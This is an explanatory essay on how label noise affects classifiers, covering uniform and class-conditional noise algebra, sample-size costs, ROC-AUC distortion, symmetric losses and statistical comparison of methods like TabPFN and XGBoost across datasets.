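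Researchers also cannot freely vary the noise rate with real errors. Wei and colleagues offer three noise levels for CIFAR-10, but they reached the highest, 40%, by deliberately selecting wrong labels, so no group of workers made errors at that rate. Jiang and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, control the rate by inserting wrong examples into clean data. These examples are more realistic than random flips, but an experimenter still decides how many to insert and where.

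Another weakness is that these studies treat the official labels as the truth. Standard test sets contain errors, and datasets with several plausible labels per example are especially problematic. Some CIFAR-100 images show a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so Wei and colleagues count a worker who chose "man" as wrong. They call the number of such images non-negligible but give no count. Workers chose "man" at least 750 times, although only 500 training images officially belong to that class. A network that learns to answer "man" for these pictures also loses accuracy on the test set. Some of the apparent damage on CIFAR-100N, and some of what methods fail to repair, may therefore be disagreement about what the picture shows.

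AlleNoise has a similar limitation. Its only mislabelled products are those whose errors a customer or an employee noticed. Its correctly labelled products are popular ones, whose categories the company's experts had checked. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully the sellers wrote the titles. Ma and colleagues declined to analyse the failures on Kaggle DR+ in more depth because they had no ground-truth labels.

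Finally, tests on real errors rarely show which property of the errors does the harm. The noise in AlleNoise is concentrated in certain categories, runs in consistent directions and depends on the individual product, and the dataset has thousands of categories of very unequal size. Wei and colleagues injected noise using the transition matrix of the crowd workers' errors, but Rączkowska and colleagues did not do the same with the sellers' errors, so nobody can tell whether the 11-point loss comes mainly from which categories sellers confuse or from which products they misplace. Finding out would require injecting errors into the clean labels.

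All of these benchmarks consist of images or text, and the classifiers are neural networks whose weights adapt to the noisy labels during training. TabPFN takes the noisy labels of a new table as input without changing its weights, so it may respond differently to systematic errors. Hu and Ghelichi's flat curve does not show whether it does, because uniform flips contain no systematic errors for the model to learn.

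## Does a flat performance curve show a robust classifier or an easy kind of noise?

If every label is equally likely to be wrong, with a probability below one half, a competent classifier with enough training data should lose almost no performance, so a flat curve is the expected result. Simple algebra explains why, and also shows which other kinds of noise would do harm that does not appear in a ROC-AUC chart.

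### What uniform flips do to class probabilities

Let p be the probability that an example with certain features is truly positive, and p̃ the probability that its recorded label is positive. A positive label can come about in two ways. The example is positive and keeps its label, which has probability p(1 − η), or it is negative and the noise flips it, which has probability (1 − p)η. The sum is

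p̃ = η + (1 − 2η) × p

At 35% noise, p̃ = 0.35 + 0.3p, so the noise squeezes all clean probabilities into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2η) × (p − ½)

Below 50% noise, the factor 1 − 2η is positive. An example that is probably positive therefore still gets a positive label more often than not, so the Bayes classifier makes the same decisions on noisy labels as on clean ones. Examples with a higher p also have a higher p̃, so the ranking doesn't change either. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this noise model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* and explained that the noise rate must stay below 50% because above it, the labels describe the opposite of the correct rule.

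With K classes, the probability that the recorded label is class j is

p̃ⱼ = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × pⱼ

Uniform label noise preserves the order of the class probabilities as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 40% noise, an example that certainly belongs to one class gets the correct label 60% of the time and each wrong label 4.4% of the time.

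Class-conditional noise offers no such guarantee, even if every class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other. Suppose annotators record class A correctly 90% of the time and as B 10% of the time, but record class B correctly 50% of the time and as A 40%. An example with an 85% chance of being B and a 15% chance of being A then gets label A 47.5% of the time and label B 44%.

The guarantee for uniform noise applies to the best possible rule, which a particular classifier may not learn. Linear discriminant analysis did not learn it when one class was rare, and a classifier that copies individual labels doesn't learn it either. Suppose the classes don't overlap, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the single most similar training example. With unlimited clean data, its ROC-AUC is 1. With 35% of the training labels flipped, it gets 35% of each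 class wrong and its ROC-AUC falls to 0.65. The flat curve that Hu and Ghelichi found therefore shows that TabPFN does not simply copy the label of the nearest row, but the same is true of any method that averages over many rows.

A method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors is better protected against uniform noise. This noise changes a rule's expected error on training labels in the same way as it changes measured accuracy on noisy test labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that the rules therefore rank in the same order by expected error with or without the noise, even if none of them is perfect. Long and Servedio's boosting algorithms lacked this protection because they minimised a convex penalty instead of the number of errors.

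### The cost in training examples

These results hold for expected values. With a limited sample, noise makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart. For example, two rules with error rates of 0% and 10% on clean labels have error rates of 35% and 38% on labels with 35% noise, and it takes many more examples to detect this smaller difference reliably.

In general, noise shrinks the gap between two rules by the factor 1 − 2η, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Angluin and Laird used this to calculate how many noisy examples are enough. Their learner has a list of N rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. In the version that Diochnos proves, the chosen rule has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples m satisfies

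m ≥ 2 / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

Angluin and Laird illustrate the goal with a customs official who wants to be 98% sure of learning to recognise smugglers with at least 80% accuracy. If the official chooses among 1,000 rules, the formula gives a required sample of about 580 searched travellers when noise is negligible, 900 at 10% noise and 6,400 at 35%.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and a cleverer method might need fewer. But in general no method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, even for learners on quantum computers. Cannings and colleagues also found it in their analysis of k-nearest neighbours. There, uniform noise multiplies the excess risk from random variation by this factor but does not change the excess risk from averaging over too wide an area, so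 the classifier can recover some of the loss by using more neighbours.

The factor gives a rough exchange rate between noisy and clean examples:

| Noise rate | Noisy examples needed to replace one clean example | Approximate value of 6,000 noisy rows, in clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 3,840 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2,160 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 960 |
| 35% | 11.1 | 540 |
| 40% | 25 | 240 |
| 45% | 100 | 60 |

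At the highest noise rate that Hu and Ghelichi tested, their 6,000 rows were thus worth roughly 540 clean ones. That may well be enough for a problem with two informative features. Suppose a classifier is given the two informative columns and divides them into a grid of 25 cells with 240 rows each. In a cell where 90% of examples are positive, 62% of the recorded labels will be positive on average, and the chance that most of the 240 labels are negative is about 1 in 15,000. In a cell where only 60% are positive, the chance of a wrong majority is about 18%, but a wrong decision there reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

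This averaging would fail if all 16 columns mattered, because splitting each column just once creates 65,536 cells, about eleven for every row. A classifier would have to rely on assumptions about the shape of the boundary, and its robustness to noise would depend on whether those assumptions were right.

The table also shows why 35% is a convenient noise level to stop at. At 40%, the same rows are worth less than half as much as at 35%, and at 45% they are worth a ninth as much. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on small training sets, where TabPFN's excess risk jumped at 40% noise.

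### ROC-AUC on noisy test labels

The argument so far assumes clean test labels. Uniform noise in the test labels lowers the measured ROC-AUC. With balanced classes, we can calculate the size of the drop by considering one recorded positive and one recorded negative, each picked at random. Let A be the ROC-AUC on clean test labels.

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − η)², and the classifier then ranks the pair as recorded with probability A.
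- Both labels are wrong with probability η², which reverses the pair, so the probability is 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is wrong with probability 2η(1 − η). Both examples then belong to the same class, and the probability is ½.

Adding the three cases gives

noisy AUC = ½ + (1 − 2η) × (A − ½)

This relation showed that Hu and Ghelichi's test labels were clean, since noisy labels would have reduced a ROC-AUC of 0.974 to 0.64 at 35% noise. A researcher who knows the noise rate can undo the distortion by dividing the measured ROC-AUC's distance from ½ by 1 − 2η. But this also magnifies random variation, by a factor of 3.3 at 35% noise. Hu and Ghelichi used test sets as large as their training sets. With 6,000 noisy test labels, the corrected ROC-AUC would have a standard error of roughly 0.02, too large to detect the drop of 0.011 in their appendix. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled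 Documents* (2019) finds the same magnification when a method trains on noisy labels to maximise ROC-AUC. Its bound on the resulting loss contains the factor 1/(θ − θ′), where θ and θ′ are the shares of true positives among the recorded positives and recorded negatives. With balanced classes and 35% uniform noise, θ − θ′ is 0.3.

### Errors in one class move the decision threshold

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula that covers every kind of noise in a two-class problem:

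p̃ = (1 − ρ₊) × p + ρ₋ × (1 − p)

Here ρ₊ is the probability that a positive example gets a negative label, ρ₋ is the probability of the reverse error, and both may depend on the features. If they add up to less than 1, most recorded labels for an example are positive when

p > (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With uniform noise the right-hand side is ½. But suppose fraud investigators miss 40% of frauds and never accuse an honest customer. Then p̃ = 0.6p, and the threshold moves to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A transaction with an 80% chance of being fraudulent is labelled as fraud only 48% of the time, so a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would classify it as honest. Multiplying every probability by 0.6 does not change the ranking.

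The harm can be large. Take the earlier example of two equally common round clusters, with class_sep set to 1 so that their centres are two units apart. With clean labels, the best classifier misses 16% of positives and has an accuracy of 84%. With 40% of the positives mislabelled, the boundary moves 0.8 units towards the positive cluster, so the classifier misses 42% of positives and its accuracy drops to 77%. Its ROC-AUC is 0.92 in both cases, so a chart like Hu and Ghelichi's would show a flat line.

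The damage is easy to repair if the error rates are known. In the fraud example, lowering the cut-off on the learned probability from 0.5 to 0.3 restores every decision. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that minimising the ordinary error rate from these noisy labels requires knowing how contaminated each class is and the true class proportions. Maximising ROC-AUC does not require this knowledge, and neither does minimising the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates. ROC-AUC is therefore a convenient training target under class-conditional noise, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of the damage.

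Even uniform noise changes the correct cut-off unless that cut-off is ½. Suppose a bank rejects applicants whose chance of default exceeds 20%. At 35% uniform noise, the recorded default rate is at least 35% for every kind of applicant, so a model that matched the recorded rates would lead the bank to reject everyone. Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of t on the clean probability should become t + η(1 − 2t) on the noisy one, where η is the noise rate. In this case, the new cut-off is 41%. If the noise rate varies between applicants, the correct cut-off varies too, so a single adjustment cannot fix all the decisions.

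TabPFN probably has this problem. According to *TabPFN*, the paper by Zhang and colleagues, pretraining minimised the log loss, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies of the labels it sees. Its predicted probabilities should therefore move towards 50% as the noise rate rises, a shift that ROC-AUC could not reveal.

### Errors concentrated in one part of the data

Label errors do the most damage where they outnumber correct labels. Suppose the two classes do not overlap and 10% of all labels are wrong, but the errors are spread evenly over a region that contains only 15% of the examples. Two thirds of the labels there are wrong, so a classifier that learns the most common recorded label in each region gets this whole region wrong, and its accuracy on the true labels is 85%. With 10% uniform noise and enough data, the same classifier would have an accuracy of 100%.

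In the worst case, a noise rate of η can make the learned rule wrong on almost 2η of the examples, because the rule can get a whole region wrong when slightly more than half the labels there are wrong. Validation on held-out labels with the same errors does not reveal this. In the example, the wrong rule agrees with 95% of the recorded labels and the correct rule with only 90%.

ROC-AUC barely changes either. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common both inside the region and outside it. The classifier gives positives in the region a probability of one third and negatives two thirds. Elsewhere it correctly gives 1 and 0. It therefore ranks a positive below a negative only when both come from the region, which is the case for 0.15², or about 2%, of positive-negative pairs. The ROC-AUC is 0.98, although 15% of the decisions are wrong.

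The classifier is not at fault, because the recorded labels would look exactly the same if the region's true classes were reversed and one third of its labels were wrong. No method can tell the two situations apart from these data alone, so a method that gets one right gets the other wrong.

Diochnos shows that a learner can withstand little deliberate corruption. An adversary who can replace a share of the training examples, choosing both the features and the labels, can make two different rules produce identical data. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 10% once the adversary controls 9.1% of the examples. Under uniform noise, a learner can reach that target at any noise rate below 50%.

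### Errors that change the ranking

Menon and colleagues prove that label noise doesn't change the optimal classifier's decisions if, for every combination of features, the chance of a wrong label is below 50% and the same for both classes. This chance may differ from one example to another. Under these conditions, any method that approaches the best possible error rate on noisy labels as data accumulates also approaches the best possible error rate on clean labels.

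The ranking, however, can change. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of default and another 70%. If the bank's records are wrong 45% of the time for applicants like the first and 10% of the time for those like the second, the recorded default rates are 54% and 66%. Both rates are still above 50%, but their order is reversed.

Menon and colleagues give a systematic version in which the error rate is half the clean probability. The formula for the noisy probability then becomes

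p̃ = p × (3/2 − p)

The noisy probability p̃ rises until the clean probability p is 0.75 and then falls. An example with a 95% chance of being positive has a noisy probability of 0.52, below the 0.54 of an example with a 60% chance. If the clean probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise rate is 25%. A classifier that learned p̃ perfectly would make the same decisions as one that learned p perfectly, so it would lose no accuracy, but its ROC-AUC would be 0.79 instead of 0.83. This is the reverse of the fraud example, where the noise reduced accuracy and left ROC-AUC unchanged, so a study that reports only one of the two measures can miss the damage.

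Noise that depends on the features isn't always harmful. People tend to make most of their errors on borderline cases. Menon and colleagues show that such noise doesn't change the optimal decisions or the ranking of examples if the error rate is the same for both classes, stays below 50% and falls steadily as examples become clearer. Their result also allows some, but not all, differences between the classes. A test that injects errors near the boundary may look more realistic than one that flips labels uniformly, but any flexible classifier may still pass it with enough data.

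With limited data, this noise can greatly reduce accuracy, because the label error rate near the boundary approaches 50%. Menon and colleagues tested this on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, after removing images near the boundary so that a linear rule could separate the rest perfectly. They flipped training labels more often for the harder images and measured accuracy on clean test labels. They compared ridge regression, a standard linear method, with the Isotron, which alternates between adjusting a weighted sum of the features and fitting a rising curve that turns the sum into a probability.

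| Training labels flipped | Ridge regression, accuracy (%) | Isotron, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| 16% | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| 30% | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 39% | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| 45% | 68.7 | 80.9 |

Up to 16% noise, both curves are nearly flat and the two methods look equally robust. They differ clearly only at higher noise rates, where both lose accuracy.

### Symmetric loss functions

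One line of research tries to build robustness to uniform noise into the training procedure. Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, define a loss function as symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses for all possible labels add up to a constant c. With two classes, a prediction that has loss ℓ under the correct label has loss c − ℓ under the wrong one. The expected loss under uniform noise is then

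(1 − η)ℓ + η(c − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηc

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values across all labels add up to a constant, the noise only rescales it and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises it with or without noise. With K classes, this holds for noise rates below (K − 1)/K. Counting errors is a symmetric loss, as is the "unhinged" penalty of van Rooyen and colleagues. The log loss is not symmetric, because the losses under the two labels add up to 1.4 for a prediction of 50% but 4.6 for a prediction of 99%. Noise therefore raises the average loss on confident predictions, even when they are right.

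Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) extended the idea to error rates that vary with the features. Menon and colleagues restate their theorem as a bound on clean loss:

clean loss after training on noisy labels ≤ lowest clean loss / (1 − 2 × highest error rate)

If some available classifier has a clean loss of zero, the bound guarantees that the classifier trained on noisy labels does too. The bound weakens quickly as the lowest clean loss rises. If the highest noise rate is 40%, the bound is five times the lowest clean loss, so when the best classifier errs 5% of the time, the one trained on noisy labels could err 25% of the time. When the best classifier errs 20% of the time, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. As Menon and colleagues point out, the theorem also does not show that excess risk disappears as data accumulates.

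If the classifier can represent any rule, the best rule under a symmetric loss is the same on clean and noisy labels, even if the classes overlap. A less flexible classifier may have to give up accuracy on one part of the data to gain it on another, and uneven noise changes how much each part counts. Examples whose labels are wrong 45% of the time count only a tenth as much as examples with clean labels, so a linear model may misclassify them to do better elsewhere.

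A flexible classifier with enough data does not need a symmetric loss, because minimising the log loss makes it learn p̃, which leads to the correct decisions under uniform noise. The choice of loss matters most for restricted classifiers, such as weighted votes, and for neural networks that would otherwise memorise wrong labels.

Computation is another obstacle. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest errors is intractable in general, though it is easy for some families of rules. The unhinged loss is easy to minimise, but Long and Servedio found that it can fail even with clean labels.

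The theory covers class-conditional noise only for some metrics. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) studies symmetric losses for ROC-AUC and balanced error, where the method does not require the error rates. The shifted threshold remains a problem for ordinary accuracy. The theory offers no direct remedy for TabPFN, because TabPFN does not minimise any loss on a new table.

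### Results that would be evidence about the classifier

A flat curve under uniform noise is better evidence when the researcher compares the model's score with a reference point. With 35% noise, 6,000 rows are worth roughly 540 clean ones, so the researcher can train the same model on each set, using the same generator for both. If the scores are similar, the model has lost about as much as the noise makes unavoidable. A much lower score on the noisy rows would point to a weakness in the model. If 540 clean rows already give a near-perfect score, the test is too easy to show much, and the researcher should use fewer rows or a larger number of informative features.

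The best attainable score is another reference point. For two round clusters on neighbouring corners, no classifier can exceed a ROC-AUC of 0.76 when class_sep is 0.5, or 0.92 when it is 1. On opposite corners, the limit for a class_sep of 0.5 is 0.84. Hu and Ghelichi reported scores of 0.92 to 0.93 with that setting, so the generator's random stretching of the clusters must have made the problem easier than the setting suggests. On real data the limit is unknown, but *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it from corrupted soft labels, such as the average of several noisy labels per example. The error shrinks with more examples and more labels per example.

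It would also help to run simple methods, such as logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours with a large k, on the same dataset. If their curves are also flat, the flatness reflects the noise and the dataset more than it reflects TabPFN. A gap between the methods would be evidence about the classifiers, as it was when TabPFN held up better than linear discriminant analysis with a rare class. Because ROC-AUC measures only ranking, reporting accuracy at a fixed threshold and the quality of the predicted probabilities alongside it would show damage that it misses.

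The most informative noise is hard to overcome but leaves the correct answer recoverable. Uniform noise at 10% is too easy, and errors that outnumber the correct labels in some region are too hard, because any method that relies on the labels will fail there. An experimenter could instead flip 40% of the labels in a quarter of the data and none elsewhere, which also gives an overall noise rate of 10%. With 6,000 rows, the 1,500 in the affected quarter would be worth only about 60 clean rows, compared with 960 under uniform 10% noise. The correct label would still be the more common one everywhere, so differences in accuracy within that quarter would reflect how well each classifier handles noise.

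## How much do results vary from dataset to dataset?

Even with well-chosen noise and a good reference point, a test on one dataset only shows how the classifiers perform on that dataset. A different classifier might perform best on another. How much the results vary depends on what the researcher changes, and an error bar may cover only one kind of change.

### Seeds, settings and generators

The smallest change is a new random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. It can change the generated examples, the flipped labels, the split into training and test sets, and the classifier's starting point. It can also change TabPFN's results through the order of the columns, which should make no difference. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues shuffled the columns of 49 datasets and compared TabPFN v2's best and worst accuracy over 15 trials (*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*,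 2026). The median gap was 2.7 percentage points, and the gap on cylinder-bands, a dataset about printing faults, was 8 points.

Results also vary with the generator's settings for class separation, clusters per class, informative features, class balance and sample size. Such settings can determine the outcome, as class balance did for linear discriminant analysis and the value of γ did in Long and Servedio's four-example problem.

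The third source of variation is the choice of generator. For example, make_classification always builds its classes from Gaussian clusters, so it cannot produce the circular boundary of the simulated problem M2.

Testing on "five seeds" can mean testing on five samples of one problem or on five different problems. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a new seed draws a new sample from the same distribution. In make_classification, it also changes the shape of the clusters, which creates a different classification problem.

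### The standard error of a comparison

Suppose a researcher measures the difference in accuracy between two classifiers on D datasets, with R seeds for each. The result for dataset d and seed r is

difference = μ + u_d + e_dr

Here μ is the average difference over all datasets of the kind in question, u_d is the amount by which dataset d departs from that average, and e_dr is the effect of the seed. If the datasets are independent draws, the standard error of the overall average is

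SE = √(σ_D²/D + σ_S²/(D × R))

where σ_D is the standard deviation between datasets and σ_S the standard deviation between seeds. Extra seeds shrink only the second term.

The next table is an illustration with invented values, σ_D = 0.03 and σ_S = 0.01. Every row uses 100 runs.

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.007 |
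| 100 | 1 | 0.003 |

A researcher with only one dataset can't estimate σ_D and would calculate the standard error from the seeds alone, as 0.01/√100 = 0.001. That standard error is correct for a claim about that dataset but thirty times too small for a claim about datasets in general.

Standard guidance on simulation studies deals mainly with variation between random seeds. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, explain the Monte Carlo standard error, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone reran the same study with different seeds. They reviewed simulation studies in one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found 93 that did not mention it. *SimEngine* (2024), which presents a simulation package for R, calls this error a vital part of any report and ties it to "a particular data-generating process". A small Monte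 Carlo error therefore shows that the researcher ran enough repetitions, but it does not measure how results would vary on other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds, which made their results for M1 and M2 very precise, but they had results for only those two problems.

With several generators, the formula gains a term σ_G²/G, where G is the number of generators and σ_G is the standard deviation between them. *Confidence HNC* used make_classification to generate all 2,160 of its datasets, so G was 1. If σ_G were 0.02, the standard error could not fall below 0.02, however many more datasets came from that function.

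### Fourteen tables, ten algorithms

In 2020, before tabular foundation models existed, Le Baher and colleagues injected uniform noise into 14 public two-class tables. The tables had between 194 and 76,000 rows, and the rarer class made up from 1.8% (Trucks) to 46.6% (Mushroom) of them. The researchers trained ten algorithms at 12 noise levels and repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, for a total of 42,000 fitted models.

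The amount of noise is scaled to the size of the rarer class. At a setting of 1, the share of wrong labels equals that class's share, π. Rare examples that keep their label then make up π(1 − π) of the table, and common examples mislabelled as rare make up (1 − π)π. Half of the recorded rare examples are therefore wrong in every table. The tables are comparable in that respect, but their overall noise rates differ widely, at 1.8% for Trucks and 46.6% for Mushroom.

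All the algorithms were stable on Trucks, but all of them got worse on Breast Cancer and Spambase as noise increased. Performance collapsed on Eye State, Phishing and Mushroom at the highest noise setting, 1.25, where between 55% and 58% of the labels were wrong. This would happen to any method that learned from these labels, because most of them fit the opposite of the correct rule.

To compare robustness across datasets, Le Baher and colleagues divided each score under noise by the score without noise and averaged the ratios. This favours datasets on which the algorithms do poorly even with clean labels, such as three small software-fault datasets where they barely beat guessing. A fall in ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.50 counts as 91% retained, whereas a fall from 0.95 to 0.50 counts as 53%, although both classifiers end up no better than guessing.

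The ratio makes weak methods look better than they are for the same reason. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, retained more of its performance with symmetric losses than with the usual ones, but it scored higher with the usual losses in most tests. On Phishing and Spambase, the symmetric losses scored higher only when more than a quarter of the labels were wrong.

In Le Baher and colleagues' tests, random forests did very well on clean labels but were among the worst methods on noisy ones. Folleco and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2008, partly on the same family of software-fault datasets. Le Baher and colleagues could not find the cause of the disagreement because the original datasets were no longer available and they did not know exactly how the earlier team had cleaned them. Their forests used trees of unlimited depth, which can memorise individual wrong labels,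 so the settings may matter as much as the data.

### Forty-nine datasets

Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with a tuned XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, 45 of them standard public ones and four synthetic, with ten seeds each. They averaged the results over seeds within each dataset, then resampled the datasets many times with replacement and used the spread of the resulting averages as a 95% interval. The interval therefore reflects differences between datasets.

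| Training data | TabPFN accuracy (%) | XGBoost accuracy (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.4 | 82.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.7 |
| Labels of central examples flipped | 82.8 | 78.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.6 |
| Labels near the class boundary flipped | 84.3 | 81.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.4 |

None of this noise is uniform. In the second row, the researchers flipped the labels of the 15% of training examples that most often appear among other examples' nearest neighbours. They designed this attack against TabPFN, which predicts much like a weighted vote of similar training examples, but TabPFN lost only 2.6 points while XGBoost lost 4.6.

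The widths of the intervals give a realistic value for σ_D. For clean data, the width of 3.7 points implies a standard error of about 0.94, which multiplied by √49 gives a σ_D of 6.6 points. The second row gives 6.4 points. Both figures include any seed variation left after averaging ten seeds, but they are more than twice the value in the illustration.

TabPFN's average lead on clean data is much smaller than this spread. If the differences were normally distributed, TabPFN would lose to XGBoost on about a third of such datasets. With this spread, a researcher would need about 40 datasets to show that a 2-point lead is not due to the choice of datasets.

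The size of the robustness advantage depends on which datasets are included. Biloš and colleagues also ran a simple neural network on 24 of the 49 datasets, with five seeds. On these 24, flipping the central labels reduced performance by 3.9 points for TabPFN, 4.8 for XGBoost and 2.8 for the neural network. TabPFN's advantage over XGBoost was therefore less than 1 point, compared with 2 points on the full set. TabPFN's loss had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points across the 24 datasets, so a researcher who tested only one of them could easily have seen no loss.

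The number of datasets can also overstate the evidence, because some datasets are related. Six of the 49 contain different measurements of the same 2,000 handwritten digits. In a test that distorted the features but not the labels, TabPFN lost 8.3 points on the 24 datasets and 3.5 after the researchers removed the digit datasets. The standard-error formula assumes that datasets are independent, so it underestimates the error when they are related.

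### Claims that rest on a few datasets

The noise test in *TabICLv2* covers only six tables, all with classes that are easy to tell apart, and at most about 25% of the training labels were wrong. The experimenters repeated it five times with new splits, and the shaded bands in their chart show the standard deviation over those runs. Because the bands measure only variation between splits of the same table, they don't show how results would differ on another table, especially one with overlapping classes.

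*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applies TabPFN to embeddings, the lists of numbers that another network uses to represent an image, a text or a sound. As uniform noise in the training labels rose from 0 to 20%, TabPFN won a growing share of its comparisons with classical methods, and the paper concludes that TabPFN is more robust to label corruption. This conclusion rests on only three datasets, one each of images, text and sounds, with five seeds per dataset. The variety of data is useful, but the 15 combinations of dataset and seed are not 15 independent tests.

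Rahaman, Quadir and Tanveer (2026), in *RoBell-RVFL*, show how much a choice of five datasets can matter. Their method is a variant of RVFL, a neural network that fits only its output weights and leaves the hidden ones at random values. It gives less weight to examples of the common class that look mislabelled or atypical. They tested it on 26 datasets without injected noise, then picked five of these at random and corrupted 5% to 40% of the labels. These are the accuracies (%) at 40% noise, with GB-RVFL, an earlier variant, for comparison:

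| Dataset | RoBell-RVFL | RVFL | GB-RVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart-stat | 49.4 | 50.6 | 77.8 |
| heart_hungarian | 64.0 | 64.0 | 55.1 |
| led7digit | 88.7 | 70.5 | 43.6 |
| monk1 | 52.1 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| vehicle2 | 76.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |

GB-RVFL beats the new method by 28 points on heart-stat but loses to it by 45 points on led7digit. On monk1, all three methods score close to 50% at every noise level, even the lowest, so this dataset can't be used to measure their robustness.

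Averaged over the noise levels, RoBell-RVFL beats GB-RVFL on all five datasets, by an average of 5.4 points. The lead is 20.5 points on led7digit but averages only 1.6 on the other four. A 95% interval for the average lead, based on the spread between the five datasets, runs from about −5 to +16 points. The paper's text gives overall averages of 78.4%, 76.8% and 76.5% for the three methods, but the figures in its table average 76.3%, 72.7% and 70.9%.

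Chance can also noticeably affect results within a single dataset. On heart-stat, GB-RVFL scored 54.3% with 5% noise and 86.4% with 10%. The extra noise is unlikely to have improved its accuracy by 32 points. The paper describes a single random split into training and test data, and an unlucky split or unlucky random weights is a more plausible explanation.

*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) compares ten models on a single task, sorting 8,054 malicious programs into seven families. A simple neural network and a support vector machine were the most robust, and the support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the training labels were wrong. Random forests were the least robust.

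Part of this would not carry over to other data. With two classes, 60% uniform noise makes the wrong label more common than the correct one, but with seven classes the correct label remains the most common up to 86% noise. The three largest families also contain 97% of the programs, so performance on the other four barely affects overall accuracy. The study's basic gradient boosting model was robust, but XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster implementations of the same general method, were not. A result for one implementation is therefore weak evidence about boosted trees in general.

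The result for random forests is more trustworthy because Le Baher and colleagues found the same weakness on quite different data. They also found that linear support vector machines were fairly stable. Agreement between two studies that used different datasets and noise schemes is better evidence than repeating either study with another 100 random seeds.

### Tests for comparing classifiers over many datasets

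The usual reference for comparing classifiers across datasets is Janez Demšar's 2006 paper, *Statistical comparisons of classifiers over multiple data sets*, which treats each dataset as one observation. Running ten seeds on each of five datasets and entering all 50 results into a significance test wrongly treats them as independent, which makes false positives more likely.

The simplest procedure is the sign test, which counts the datasets on which one classifier beats another. With five datasets, even five wins are not significant at the usual 5% level, because one of two equally good classifiers would win all five 6.25% of the time. A classifier needs six wins with six datasets and 18 with 26. By Rahaman and colleagues' count on clean labels, RoBell-RVFL reached 18 wins against two of the seven classifiers it was compared with. Their 26 datasets also appear to include some data twice,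 under names such as "haberman" and "haberman_survival".

For two classifiers, Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes account of how large the differences are relative to each other. For more than two, he recommends the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the k classifiers on every dataset, calculates the average rank R_j of each and computes

χ² = 12D / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4)

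If all the classifiers were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to (k + 1)/2 and χ² would be small. For Rahaman and colleagues' eight methods on 26 datasets, χ² is 18.4, above the 5% threshold of 14.1. This shows that the methods are not all equally good. Finding which ones differ requires pairwise tests, corrected for the number of pairs.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide real differences. On TALENT, a collection of 300 real tables, the diagrams that compare all methods at once show no significant gap between TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN with extra training on real data. A direct test of how often TabICLv2 was more accurate gave a p-value of 0.0018. The direct test is appropriate if the researcher planned that comparison in advance, but picking the most promising pair after seeing the results would make chance differences look significant.

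A classifier can beat another on most datasets and still have a worse average rank. On TabArena, TabICLv2 beat AutoGluon 1.5, a system that combines many models, on 57% of datasets, but its average rank was worse (4.82 against 3.88). Its developers suggest that it did poorly on a few unusual datasets. For someone worried about label noise, these failures may matter more than the typical result.

A study of robustness should apply any of these tests to the loss on each dataset, meaning the score with clean training labels minus the score with noisy ones. If a researcher compares only the scores under noise, a classifier that was better from the start will look robust. In the 49-dataset study, TabPFN led XGBoost by 2.4 points when labels near the boundary were wrong, but it had led by 2.6 with clean labels, so this noise hurt both about equally.

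### No natural population of synthetic datasets

The standard-error formula assumes that the datasets are a random sample from some population. For synthetic data, somebody has to define that population. Setting a range for each generator parameter is not enough, because the range doesn't determine how often class_sep should be 0.5 rather than 2, and there is no natural frequency to copy.

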